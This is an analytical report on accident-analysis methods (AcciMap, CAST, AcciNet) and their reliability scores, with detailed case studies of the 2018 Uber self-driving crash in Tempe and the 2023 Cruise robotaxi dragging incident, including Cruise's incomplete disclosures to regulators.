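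In the Sewol comparison, the two AcciMap studies shared 38 percent of their causal factors and the two STAMP studies shared 65 percent. Overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 percent. An earlier conference version, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), gave 31 percent for AcciMap and 61 percent for STAMP for the same four studies. The figures may have changed because someone has to decide whether two differently worded factors are the same. With only one pair of studies for each method, the gap between AcciMap and STAMP could also come from the particular analysts or the sources they used. The conference version found that each study's recommendations reflected its analyst's focus and knowledge.

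Analysts given fixed categories can still disagree about how to classify the same factors. Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, tested a scheme for organizations that run outdoor activities, with 14 broad codes and 107 specific ones. Eleven practitioners coded a ready-made list of factors from four incident reports on two occasions, so they didn't have to find the factors or connect them. Each practitioner's two sets of codes agreed fairly well, at 83.6 percent for the broad codes and 74 percent for the specific ones. Agreement between practitioners was lower, at 68.8 percent and then 73.9 percent for the broad codes, and 58.5 percent and then 64.1 percent for the specific ones. Agreement with the scheme's creators on the specific codes was 67.6 and 70.8 percent. Researchers in this field usually want at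 least 70 to 80 percent, and Goode and colleagues concluded that the scheme was not yet reliable or valid enough.

### How the scoring works

Percentages can flatter an analyst, because some matches happen by luck. Suppose an expert goes through 60 candidate factors for an AI incident and accepts 30. An analyst picks 25 from the same list, and 15 of them are among the expert's 30. That gives four numbers:

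- 15 hits (H), which both accepted;
- 10 false alarms (FA), which only the analyst accepted;
- 15 misses (M), which only the expert accepted;
- 20 correct rejections (CR), which neither accepted.

The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four:

(H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

Here the score is (15 × 20 − 10 × 15) / √(25 × 30 × 30 × 35), or 150 / 887, which is about 0.17. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what random picking would produce on average. The score is low even though 60 percent of the analyst's 25 picks were right, because the expert had accepted half the factors on the list. Random picking would have got 12 or 13 of the 25 right on average, two or three fewer than the analyst did.

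*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) used this coefficient to compare practitioners' analyses with an expert one. The study tested AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that attaches factors to a network of tasks. All three had weak to moderate scores, below the 0.8 the researchers considered acceptable. The researchers judged the validity of all three unsatisfactory.

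The follow-up on reliability, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2024), is the most detailed study of the question so far. In it, 30 safety practitioners analysed the Uber crash in Tempe using AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) had compared eight methods on the same accident and recommended AcciMap. The practitioners each spent an hour on each method and repeated all three analyses four weeks later, for a total of 180 hours. For AcciMap, they received 37 contributory factors, placed them on eight system levels and then drew the arrows between them. For CAST, they received 17 factors and a finished diagram of the control structure, matched each factor to a part of the diagram and classified it as a type of control or feedback failure. AcciNet also involved matching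 and then classifying.

The researchers compared analysts with each other using the second attempts of ten of the more experienced participants. The table gives the main results. The hit rate is the share of one analyst's choices that the other analyst also made.

| Measure | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst, four weeks apart: correlation | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Two analysts: correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
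| Two analysts, placing the factors: hit rate | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Two analysts, drawing arrows (AcciMap) or classifying (CAST, AcciNet): hit rate | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Analysts who used CAST were clearly more consistent with one another, and Hulme and colleagues recommend it to practitioners who work alone or in small teams. They suggest that CAST's control diagram and simple categories helped. But the tasks also differed in difficulty. With 37 factors there are 1,332 possible arrows, counting both directions, while the CAST users had fewer than half as many factors and drew no arrows. So the result doesn't establish that CAST users would agree more about what caused what.

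The arrows were the least reliable part of the AcciMap. A typical pair of analysts shared about a quarter of them. Analysts didn't reproduce their own arrows well either. After four weeks their average hit rate was 0.36, and only four of the 30 scored clearly above moderate. In *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, Salmon, King and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when 67 health workers in Queensland analysed a medication error. The workers' agreement with experts was high on which level each factor belonged to, but only moderate on the links between factors.

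### What one analyst's map is worth

These scores suggest that in a single analyst's map of an AI incident, the boxes are more reliable than the arrows. This is a problem because the explanation is in the arrows, each of which is a counterfactual claim. If a second analyst would draw only one in four of them, a reader can't take an arrow as evidence that a factor passed the first test. The analyst has to write out the reason for each arrow and cite the source, so that a reader can check it.

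The methods' actual reliability could be higher or lower than the scores. Some disagreement about arrows is harmless. If one analyst draws an arrow straight from a budget cut to a missed fault and another routes it through a shortage of testers, they count as disagreeing even though they believe the same explanation. Hulme and colleagues' participants may also have agreed less because most were new to the methods and had only an hour for each analysis. But the researchers had already identified the factors for them, from an accident with an unusually full official record, whereas somebody analysing a typical database entry has to find the factors in a few news articles. Hulme and colleagues expect that agreement would have been lower if participants had built their own control diagrams or done the investigating.

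Safety researchers disagree about how much reliability matters. Seven of them give their views in Salmon, Read and colleagues' *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (2020). Paul Salmon thinks low agreement can be useful, because a manager and a front-line worker see different parts of the system and their combined map is more complete than either one's. Neville Stanton thinks a profession that can't say whether its methods are reliable has no right to expect to be taken seriously, though he accepts that high reliability may be undesirable when people use a method creatively.

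Salmon is right about finding candidate causes, but combining maps doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate, because it collects mistakes along with insights, as Hulme and colleagues (including Salmon and Stanton) point out. *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram* found that pooling improved both reliability and validity for a different technique, when novices worked alone and then merged their results. For an AI incident, it makes sense for at least two people to draw the map separately and then go back to the documents wherever they disagree. This takes time, and lack of time was already the most common obstacle in *Evaluating the use of systems thinking methods in healthcare*, in which King, Read and colleagues (2025) followed 67 Australian health workers for six months after training them to use AcciMaps.

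None of these studies included a model-centric method, so they can't show whether engineers would agree more often about a fault in a model. Engineers probably would in simple cases, where they can check a suspected cause by experiment. For a management decision, the nearest thing to an experiment is a record of what the managers would otherwise have done, such as a test plan they cut short or a release date they moved.

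## The Uber self-driving crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Safety researchers drew an AcciMap of the crash before federal investigators published their final report, so readers can check the map against much better evidence than the researchers had.

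### The last six seconds

The technical details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a test route that Uber's fleet had driven some 50,000 times. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path using its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane.

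Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that they would cross, it had to track their movement while continuing to classify them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
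|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
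| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it started tracking her again as a new object. When the classification stayed the same for two readings in a row, the software predicted that she would travel along the road like a car or a cyclist. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking in.

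By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan was impossible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, without alerting the operator. Uber said false alarms would otherwise have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software could brake up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

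The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

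### The best model-centric account

An engineer could write an excellent postmortem from this record. It would explain that the software kept changing its classification of a person pushing a bicycle, discarded her earlier positions at each change, and had no rule that a pedestrian in the middle of the road was probably crossing it. As a result, the software did not identify the danger until more than four seconds after first detecting her. The braking rules then delayed braking for most of the remaining time, and the Volvo system that might have stopped the car was off.

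The engineer could also estimate how much each fault mattered. When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If *v* is the car's speed, *a* its braking and *d* the distance, the speed at impact is √(*v*² − 2*ad*). Full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But under the jerk limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, so the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. These rough figures suggest that removing the one-second suppression alone would have achieved little. The software needed to predict her path earlier or brake much more abruptly.

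After the crash, Uber's new software kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, braked even when that could only make a crash less severe, and had a jerk limit four times as high as before. Uber also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is strong evidence for the model-centric account.

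Uber's braking rules depended on the operator, but the account doesn't explain why she failed to act. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Interior video showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show. A model-centric postmortem can record her inattention as human error, but it can't explain why Uber relied on a single person whom nobody was checking.

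### The early AcciMap

In *Models and methods for collision analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues examined the people and organizations around the car. They tried eight methods on the Uber crash to find one that a future British road-accident investigator could use, working from a short preliminary NTSB report and news articles. Their Actor Map has 19 actors, and their AcciMap shows 39 decisions, actions and events. They used eight levels instead of the usual six, adding national committees and international influences at the top.

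Their account begins with the lack of national and international standards for testing automated vehicles. California regulators revoked the registrations of Uber's cars because the company had refused to apply for permits. The governor of Arizona then encouraged Uber to test there. At Uber, engineers disabled Volvo's emergency braking, and operators worked alone on eight-hour shifts, watching the road while making notes on a tablet. At the scene, a paved area on the central reservation looked like part of a pedestrian crossing.

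The researchers judged AcciMap the best of the eight methods, but two of the four sets of criteria, the six system levels and the seven principles of accident theory, came from Rasmussen's own work. The researchers admit it is perhaps no surprise that AcciMap covered all six levels and every principle except the gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice. On methodological criteria such as reliability, it tied with fault tree analysis, a 1960s engineering technique that breaks an accident down into combinations of necessary events. The researchers rated the practical criteria, such as ease of use, from their own experience.

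The trial does show that the choice of method affects how far up the hierarchy an analysis goes. The fault tree stopped at the design of the operators' shifts, and the HFACS analysis stopped at Uber's organization. But the CAST analysis also found failures at every level up to government, so the trial supports using a multi-level method more strongly than it supports choosing AcciMap over CAST.

### The map against the final report

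The table sets the main points of the early analysis beside the later findings.

| Factor | *Models and methods for collision analysis* | NTSB final report |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's braking | Uber disabled it to avoid an erratic ride | Off because the two systems' radars could interfere and their brake commands could conflict |
| Uber's software | Misclassified Herzberg, then called for braking that was disabled | Lost her earlier positions, suppressed braking, and would not brake merely to soften a crash |
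| Operator's attention | Possibly on her phone, possibly on Uber's tablet | On her phone; she had not used the tablet for 19 minutes |
| Working conditions | Alone, on long shifts, with too many tasks | Uber had removed the second operator five months earlier; no evidence of fatigue |
| Supervision | Uber's plans failed to identify risky behaviour by drivers | Uber had cameras in the cars but rarely reviewed the video |
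| Safety management | Uber needs a full analysis of human and technical risks | No safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan |
| Regulation | No standards or guidance for testing | Voluntary federal self-assessment and no application process in Arizona, but industry guidelines since 2015 |
| Road | Unlit, with a misleading paved area | Adequately lit, with paving that looked like a pathway |

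The researchers identified several of the most important factors early: the lone operator, the disabled Volvo braking and the weak regulation. They advised putting two people in each car and leaving the Volvo system on, and Uber did both when it resumed testing in December 2018. They also wanted permits for road tests, and the NTSB later recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

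Some of their factors fail the counterfactual test. They recommended better street lighting, but investigators who visited the site at night found the lighting good enough for an attentive operator to see Herzberg. In a police test, an officer in the same car could see a stand-in from 637 feet away. Long shifts are also a poor explanation, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The researchers also seem to have merged two braking systems. Uber's software was following its own rule not to brake, rather than waiting for Volvo's brakes to respond. A more careful use of AcciMap would probably not have caught these mistakes, because the early sources gave little reason to doubt them.

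The biggest omissions concern what happened inside Uber. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, even using motorized dummies on a closed course, but its software did not assign the goal of crossing the street to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But it usually checked video only after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash. The head of operations was also acting as safety manager, with no experience in safety management. These facts are more useful than a general call for risk analysis because they identify decisions that Uber could have made differently.

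The early analysis included the paved area as a factor, though it isn't on the NTSB's list of causes. In its final report, the NTSB described the area and noted that the city later replaced it with rocks, but didn't say that it contributed to the crash. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues treated it as a reason Herzberg crossed there and recommended fencing off such places. They may be right, but investigators couldn't establish how she had reached the central reservation, so there is no way to tell whether a fence would have changed her route.

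Many of the researchers' 21 recommendations also overlap. Ten are for the top four levels, and most of these are for different bodies to develop or enforce standards and laws for automated vehicles. Some of the other 11 are much more specific, such as having the two operators regularly swap the jobs of watching the road and making notes.

Unlike an AcciMap, the NTSB report ranks the causes of the crash. It names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. A reader who stops at the probable cause will conclude that a distracted driver caused the crash, although most of the report's analysis concerns Uber and its regulators.

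### Macrae's five domains

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the crash with the final report available. The 48 sources included NTSB documents, Uber's safety reviews and 23 press reports, some based on leaked company material. Macrae labelled each relevant fact, compared the labels and grouped them into 24 patterns, which fall into five domains of risk:

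- **Structural:** failures spread because parts of the system depend on each other. Uber could put new software on public roads without first requiring it to meet a set standard on a test track.
- **Organizational:** the company or its regulators lack the means to catch errors. Uber had no safety management system.
- **Technological:** the equipment has limits that make it fail or hide a hazard. The software lost an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's class.
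- **Epistemic:** people don't learn what they need to know about the system. Staff reportedly took days to review serious near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement.
- **Cultural:** shared beliefs and priorities make danger seem normal. Managers reportedly paid great attention to the number of miles the cars drove themselves.

These domains group weaknesses by kind rather than by system level, so regulators and Uber's managers both fall under the organizational domain. This makes the framework less useful than an AcciMap for identifying who could have acted, and it shows no causal links that a reader could test. The patterns also can't be counted as separate causes, because Macrae uses the one-second suppression of braking to illustrate four of them, in three domains.

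The framework is better at highlighting what people inside the company knew. Official crash figures may have reassured Uber's managers. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. But Macrae cites press reports that in the weeks before Herzberg's death the system was disengaging every one to three miles, and that one manager had warned that the fleet was producing more incidents than staff could review. Staff reportedly had no authority to halt testing if they thought the cars were unsafe. If those reports are accurate, calling the crash foreseeable is more than hindsight, because someone had described part of the problem beforehand.

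### Applying the three tests

The multi-level accounts clearly add factors that pass the counterfactual test. The best supported is Uber's removal of the second operator in autumn 2017, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop, and so might not have seen Herzberg in time either. But the driver would have been much less likely to stream television for a whole trip with a colleague beside her. Regular video checks would probably have helped too, by catching or deterring phone use, although there is no evidence about what she had done on earlier shifts.

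The lack of a safety manager is less directly connected to the crash, but it helps to explain how these decisions combined. Uber's engineers restricted emergency braking on the assumption that an alert operator would step in. Its operations staff cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked whether the remaining one was alert. As at Zeebrugge, each decision had a reasonable justification, but nobody had the full-time job of noticing that together they had left the car with almost no protection.

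The case that Arizona's regulation contributed to the crash is weaker than the NTSB's list of contributing factors suggests. A California permit required the operator to monitor the car actively, but Uber's own rules already required that. Even Pennsylvania's guidance, issued after the crash, allowed a single operator above 25 mph if the operator had enhanced training. A strict review of Uber's plans might have exposed its poor supervision, but only if the reviewers had asked for evidence that anyone watched the video. The NTSB itself notes that no comprehensive study has shown whether such state rules work.

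The results are mixed on the second test, why the crash happened here and not elsewhere. All of Uber's Volvos had the same software and operators regularly met jaywalkers, so the software doesn't explain why this encounter was fatal. The operator's distraction explains it better. Uber's management made such distraction more likely and harder to detect, but it did so for every car with one operator. The obvious comparison is with Uber's tests before autumn 2017, when each car had two operators, but the final report doesn't record how often the second person prevented an accident. Arizona's lack of rules fails this test, because Pennsylvania had no testing guidance either when Uber was driving in Pittsburgh before the crash.

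The third test, whether the analysis leads to new preventive measures, gives the clearest result. Uber returned to two operators, moved safety staff into a department independent of the developers, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. An engineer might have suggested the camera after reading the model-centric account, but the other measures come from looking at how Uber organized its tests. Unlike a correction to how the software handles jaywalkers, they also protect against undiscovered software faults.

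### Whether the method or the evidence did the work

Access to evidence contributed more to explaining this crash than the method of analysis did. The NTSB examined the roles of Uber's management, Arizona and the federal regulator without using an AcciMap. Uber gave it the car's data, internal policies and disciplinary figures, and its investigators interviewed operators and supervisors. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues examined the same levels using only public sources, but their findings there were more general and some of their facts were wrong.

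The NTSB did have its own method, though. It compared Uber with the four parts of a standard safety management system: safety policy, risk management, checks on whether the safeguards work, and training and communication. An investigator with that list will ask for a safety plan and records of video checks even if the first evidence points to a distracted driver. The investigation therefore shows that investigators can work without an AcciMap, though they may still need some other systematic way of looking beyond the car.

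Official access also left a gap, because the NTSB relied on Uber to explain the braking rules. Uber said it was worried about false alarms. Press reports that Macrae cites add that in November 2017 Uber set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride and removed emergency braking from its software a few days later. The two explanations are compatible, since braking hard for a false alarm is both dangerous and unpleasant. But if passenger comfort did influence the decision, it belongs on the map at the level of company management, and the evidence for it came from journalists and their sources inside Uber.

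## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. The taxi stopped, then pulled away with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM). Cruise commissioned two investigations. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, looked for the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators after the crash. Cruise released both reports in a filing to a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). Both investigators had the company's cooperation but no power to compel evidence.

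### From the first collision to the final stop

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the lane nearer the kerb, beside a Nissan. After the light turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

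Exponent reconstructed the robotaxi's actions from its recorded data. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's route and did not check whether the two might hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The robotaxi sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified object, and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it struck her. Its left front wheel ran over her before it stopped.

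The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over, out of traffic, after a side collision. The software inferred the point of impact from the object's tracked position just before the collision. By then the woman was so close that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, and it started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

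The car reached 7.7 mph, and its programming allowed it to continue for up to 100 feet. But the pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds put the software into a fault mode. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after first hitting her, with a tyre on her legs.

### The technical causes and the fix

Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault. It called the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact the root cause of the dragging, and the map error a contributing factor. The two errors are equally important by the counterfactual test, because the car would probably have stayed where it was if either had been absent. Exponent also found that the failure to recognize the woman as a person did not affect the pullover, because the collision software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

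The study is less convincing on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. According to its summary, the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But by its own calculation, the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, when it was 6.55 metres away. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. At the speeds Exponent gives, the robotaxi was about 23 metres away at that point, more than three times the distance it needed. The explanation may be in the parts that Cruise withheld. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre on internet law, criticized the technical report as heavily redacted and described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants.

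Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, given typical reaction times at night. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

On 2 November, Cruise filed a recall of 950 units of its driving system. The company had developed an update that would have kept the car stationary after this collision, and promised to install it before resuming driverless operations. The update is a sensible remedy, and a model-centric postmortem could reasonably end with it.

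### What Cruise told the regulators

Three agencies supervised Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated paid rides. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety at the federal level. It is separate from the NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash.

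Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood leading to the car, but that this information did not reach senior managers in time. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved with the woman under it. More than 100 employees had received this information before the day's main meetings with officials.

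Senior managers were preoccupied with news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Staff showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. They also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after the communications team had learned otherwise.

Cruise planned to play the full 45-second video for officials and wait for questions. In its notes preparing for the NHTSA meeting, Cruise called the dragging the "biggest issue", but nobody planned to raise it first. Connection problems interrupted the video at the NHTSA meeting and, according to Cruise's staff, at the DMV meeting. Neither agency asked about the dragging. The DMV later said Cruise had not shown it that part of the video, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer couldn't determine whether it had.

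That afternoon the same engineer played the video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials over a working connection. Cruise's staff again didn't bring up the dragging, but the officials noticed and asked about it. The bad connection therefore probably explains why the regulators missed what the city's officials saw. It could hide something so serious because Cruise had decided to rely on the video.

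Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but the DMV got its copy only on 13 October. Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, on 3 and 10 October, although the agency had asked for post-crash details in its crash-reporting order. A paralegal prepared both reports. Senior staff reviewed the wording of the first, but there is no evidence that a lawyer saw the second before Cruise filed it. Cruise included the dragging in a third report on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

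Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Its recommendations included a dedicated regulatory team, a smaller crisis team, and having both a lawyer and a senior safety official or engineer approve every crash report. It said the evidence did not establish that anybody had intended to mislead the regulators.

### Suspension, fines and a criminal charge

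The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the car's behaviour raised doubts about how the rest of the fleet would respond to similar incidents and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover. Cruise then paused driverless operations in all its markets. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff.

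The fines were small in comparison. On 1 December 2023 the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for withholding information. Cruise offered $75,000 the following month, and the final fine was $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October 2023 into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and on 30 September 2024 it announced a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete crash reports. Cruise also had to submit regular reports and meet the agency every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*.

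Federal prosecutors also brought a criminal case against Cruise. On 14 November 2024, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation (Shepardson, 2024, *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*). It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge while the company meets certain conditions. The agreement lasts three years (Claims Journal, 2024).

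This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent. The U.S. Attorney's Office had charged Cruise with providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. Quinn Emanuel had already established that many employees knew about the dragging before Cruise filed the first report, so the basic facts weren't in dispute. A settlement doesn't prove what any one employee intended, and companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, so its judgement of their motives deserves less weight than its timeline. The internal inquiry still counted in Cruise's favour, as officials cited it when they explained the agreement, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

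### Koopman's analysis

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines in the two reports and drew safety lessons that neither report had tried to draw. His analysis starts before the collision with the Nissan. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care when they approach someone in a crosswalk. At a lower speed, the robotaxi would have had more time to react when she came back into its lane.

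Koopman also criticizes the decision to let the car move again without human approval. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. If it had waited for them, they could have kept it still. They had received a video of the collision within seconds, and one operator recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet. The lack of human approval is a better-supported cause of the dragging than anything in the law firm's report. Requiring that approval before a car moves after a possible injury would be a broader remedy than Cruise's update, because it would also work when the software misreads a collision in some new way.

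Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A person behind the wheel would probably have prevented the dragging or cut it short, since the car moved for about seven seconds after its brief stop. The Uber crash showed that a safety driver may not be watching the road, but even a distracted one would probably have felt the car run over somebody. Earlier incidents had also shown that Cruise's cars handled unusual situations badly, although they didn't involve a trapped pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive describes complaints about stranded and erratic Cruise cars almost from the start of service in summer 2022. In August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV restricted the size of the fleet.

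It is less certain why Cruise adopted the pullover rule. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have been responding to public criticism of robotaxis that blocked traffic. The only reason the published reports give is to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop after something has gone wrong. An AcciMap would therefore need a dotted arrow from public pressure to the pullover rule, to mark the link as uncertain.

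Some Cruise staff called the crash scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a car can foreseeably throw a pedestrian into the next lane. His reply benefits from some hindsight, because few engineers would have predicted the whole sequence. But they only needed to make the car slow down near any collision and stay still after hitting something that might be a person.

### Two sets of causes

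An AcciMap normally shows the causes of one outcome, but this case has two: the woman's injuries, and Cruise's loss of its permit after it failed to disclose the dragging. The table lists the causes of each separately.

| System level | Causes of the injury | Causes of the failed disclosure and lost permit |
|---|---|---|
| Government | None established; possibly political pressure to keep traffic moving | None established; city officials noticed the dragging but had no power over robotaxis |
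| Regulators and standards bodies | None established; the DMV allowed driverless operation | The DMV learned of the pullover from another agency and lost confidence in Cruise |
| Company management | Cruise ran the cars without safety drivers | Leaders focused on news coverage; nobody took charge of disclosure |
| Technical and operational management | The car could move after a collision without human approval | Information from contractors arrived late; lawyers supervised the crash reports poorly |
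| People and processes at the time | The woman crossed against the signal; the Nissan's driver hit her | Staff relied on the video and did not mention the dragging |
| Model, equipment and surroundings | The software braked late and misread the collision; the map was wrong | The video connection failed |

The case for blaming regulators for the injury is weak. Permit conditions requiring safety drivers or a wait for remote approval could have prevented the dragging, but there is no evidence that officials had considered either. California did require driverless cars to reach a minimal risk condition when their systems failed, but the rule, as Quinn Emanuel quotes it, requires only a low-risk state, and Cruise's own emergency stop was designed to keep the car in its lane.

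The other column has a more direct link between levels. If Cruise's staff had told the DMV about the dragging on 3 October, the DMV would have had only one ground for the suspension instead of two. It might still have acted on that one, but Koopman thinks the agency's anger at feeling misled mattered more than the crash.

### Whether the organizational findings explain the harm

One answer is that they explain only the aftermath. Everything Quinn Emanuel investigated in detail happened after the car had come to rest, so none of it could have caused the woman's injuries. The better crash reports and smaller crisis team it recommended would have helped the regulators, but they wouldn't have kept the car from moving.

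The other answer is that the response revealed weaknesses that had already made a crash more likely. Quinn Emanuel says the response reflected weaknesses that already existed in the company. Managers who worried so much about bad publicity may also have worried more about a car that blocked traffic than about one that moved too soon. If contractors' reports of earlier incidents had reached engineers as slowly as news of the dragging reached senior managers, Cruise would have missed chances to learn from those incidents.

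Cruise's response also affected the risk to other pedestrians. On 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it. Driverless cars with the same weakness stayed on California's roads for another three weeks, until the DMV suspended the permits. An analysis of why other pedestrians remained at risk would have to include that decision, even though it was made after the woman was dragged.

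The first answer has much better evidence as an explanation of the pedestrian's injuries. The second is plausible, but nothing in the published record shows that fear of publicity shaped the pullover rule or that Cruise had ignored a report about it. The investigators didn't look for such evidence. Quinn Emanuel excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and operations from its inquiry, and Exponent excluded the company's wider safety systems and culture. Exponent's report covered the software up to the final stop and Quinn Emanuel's covered management after it, but neither covered how management had approved the pullover rule.

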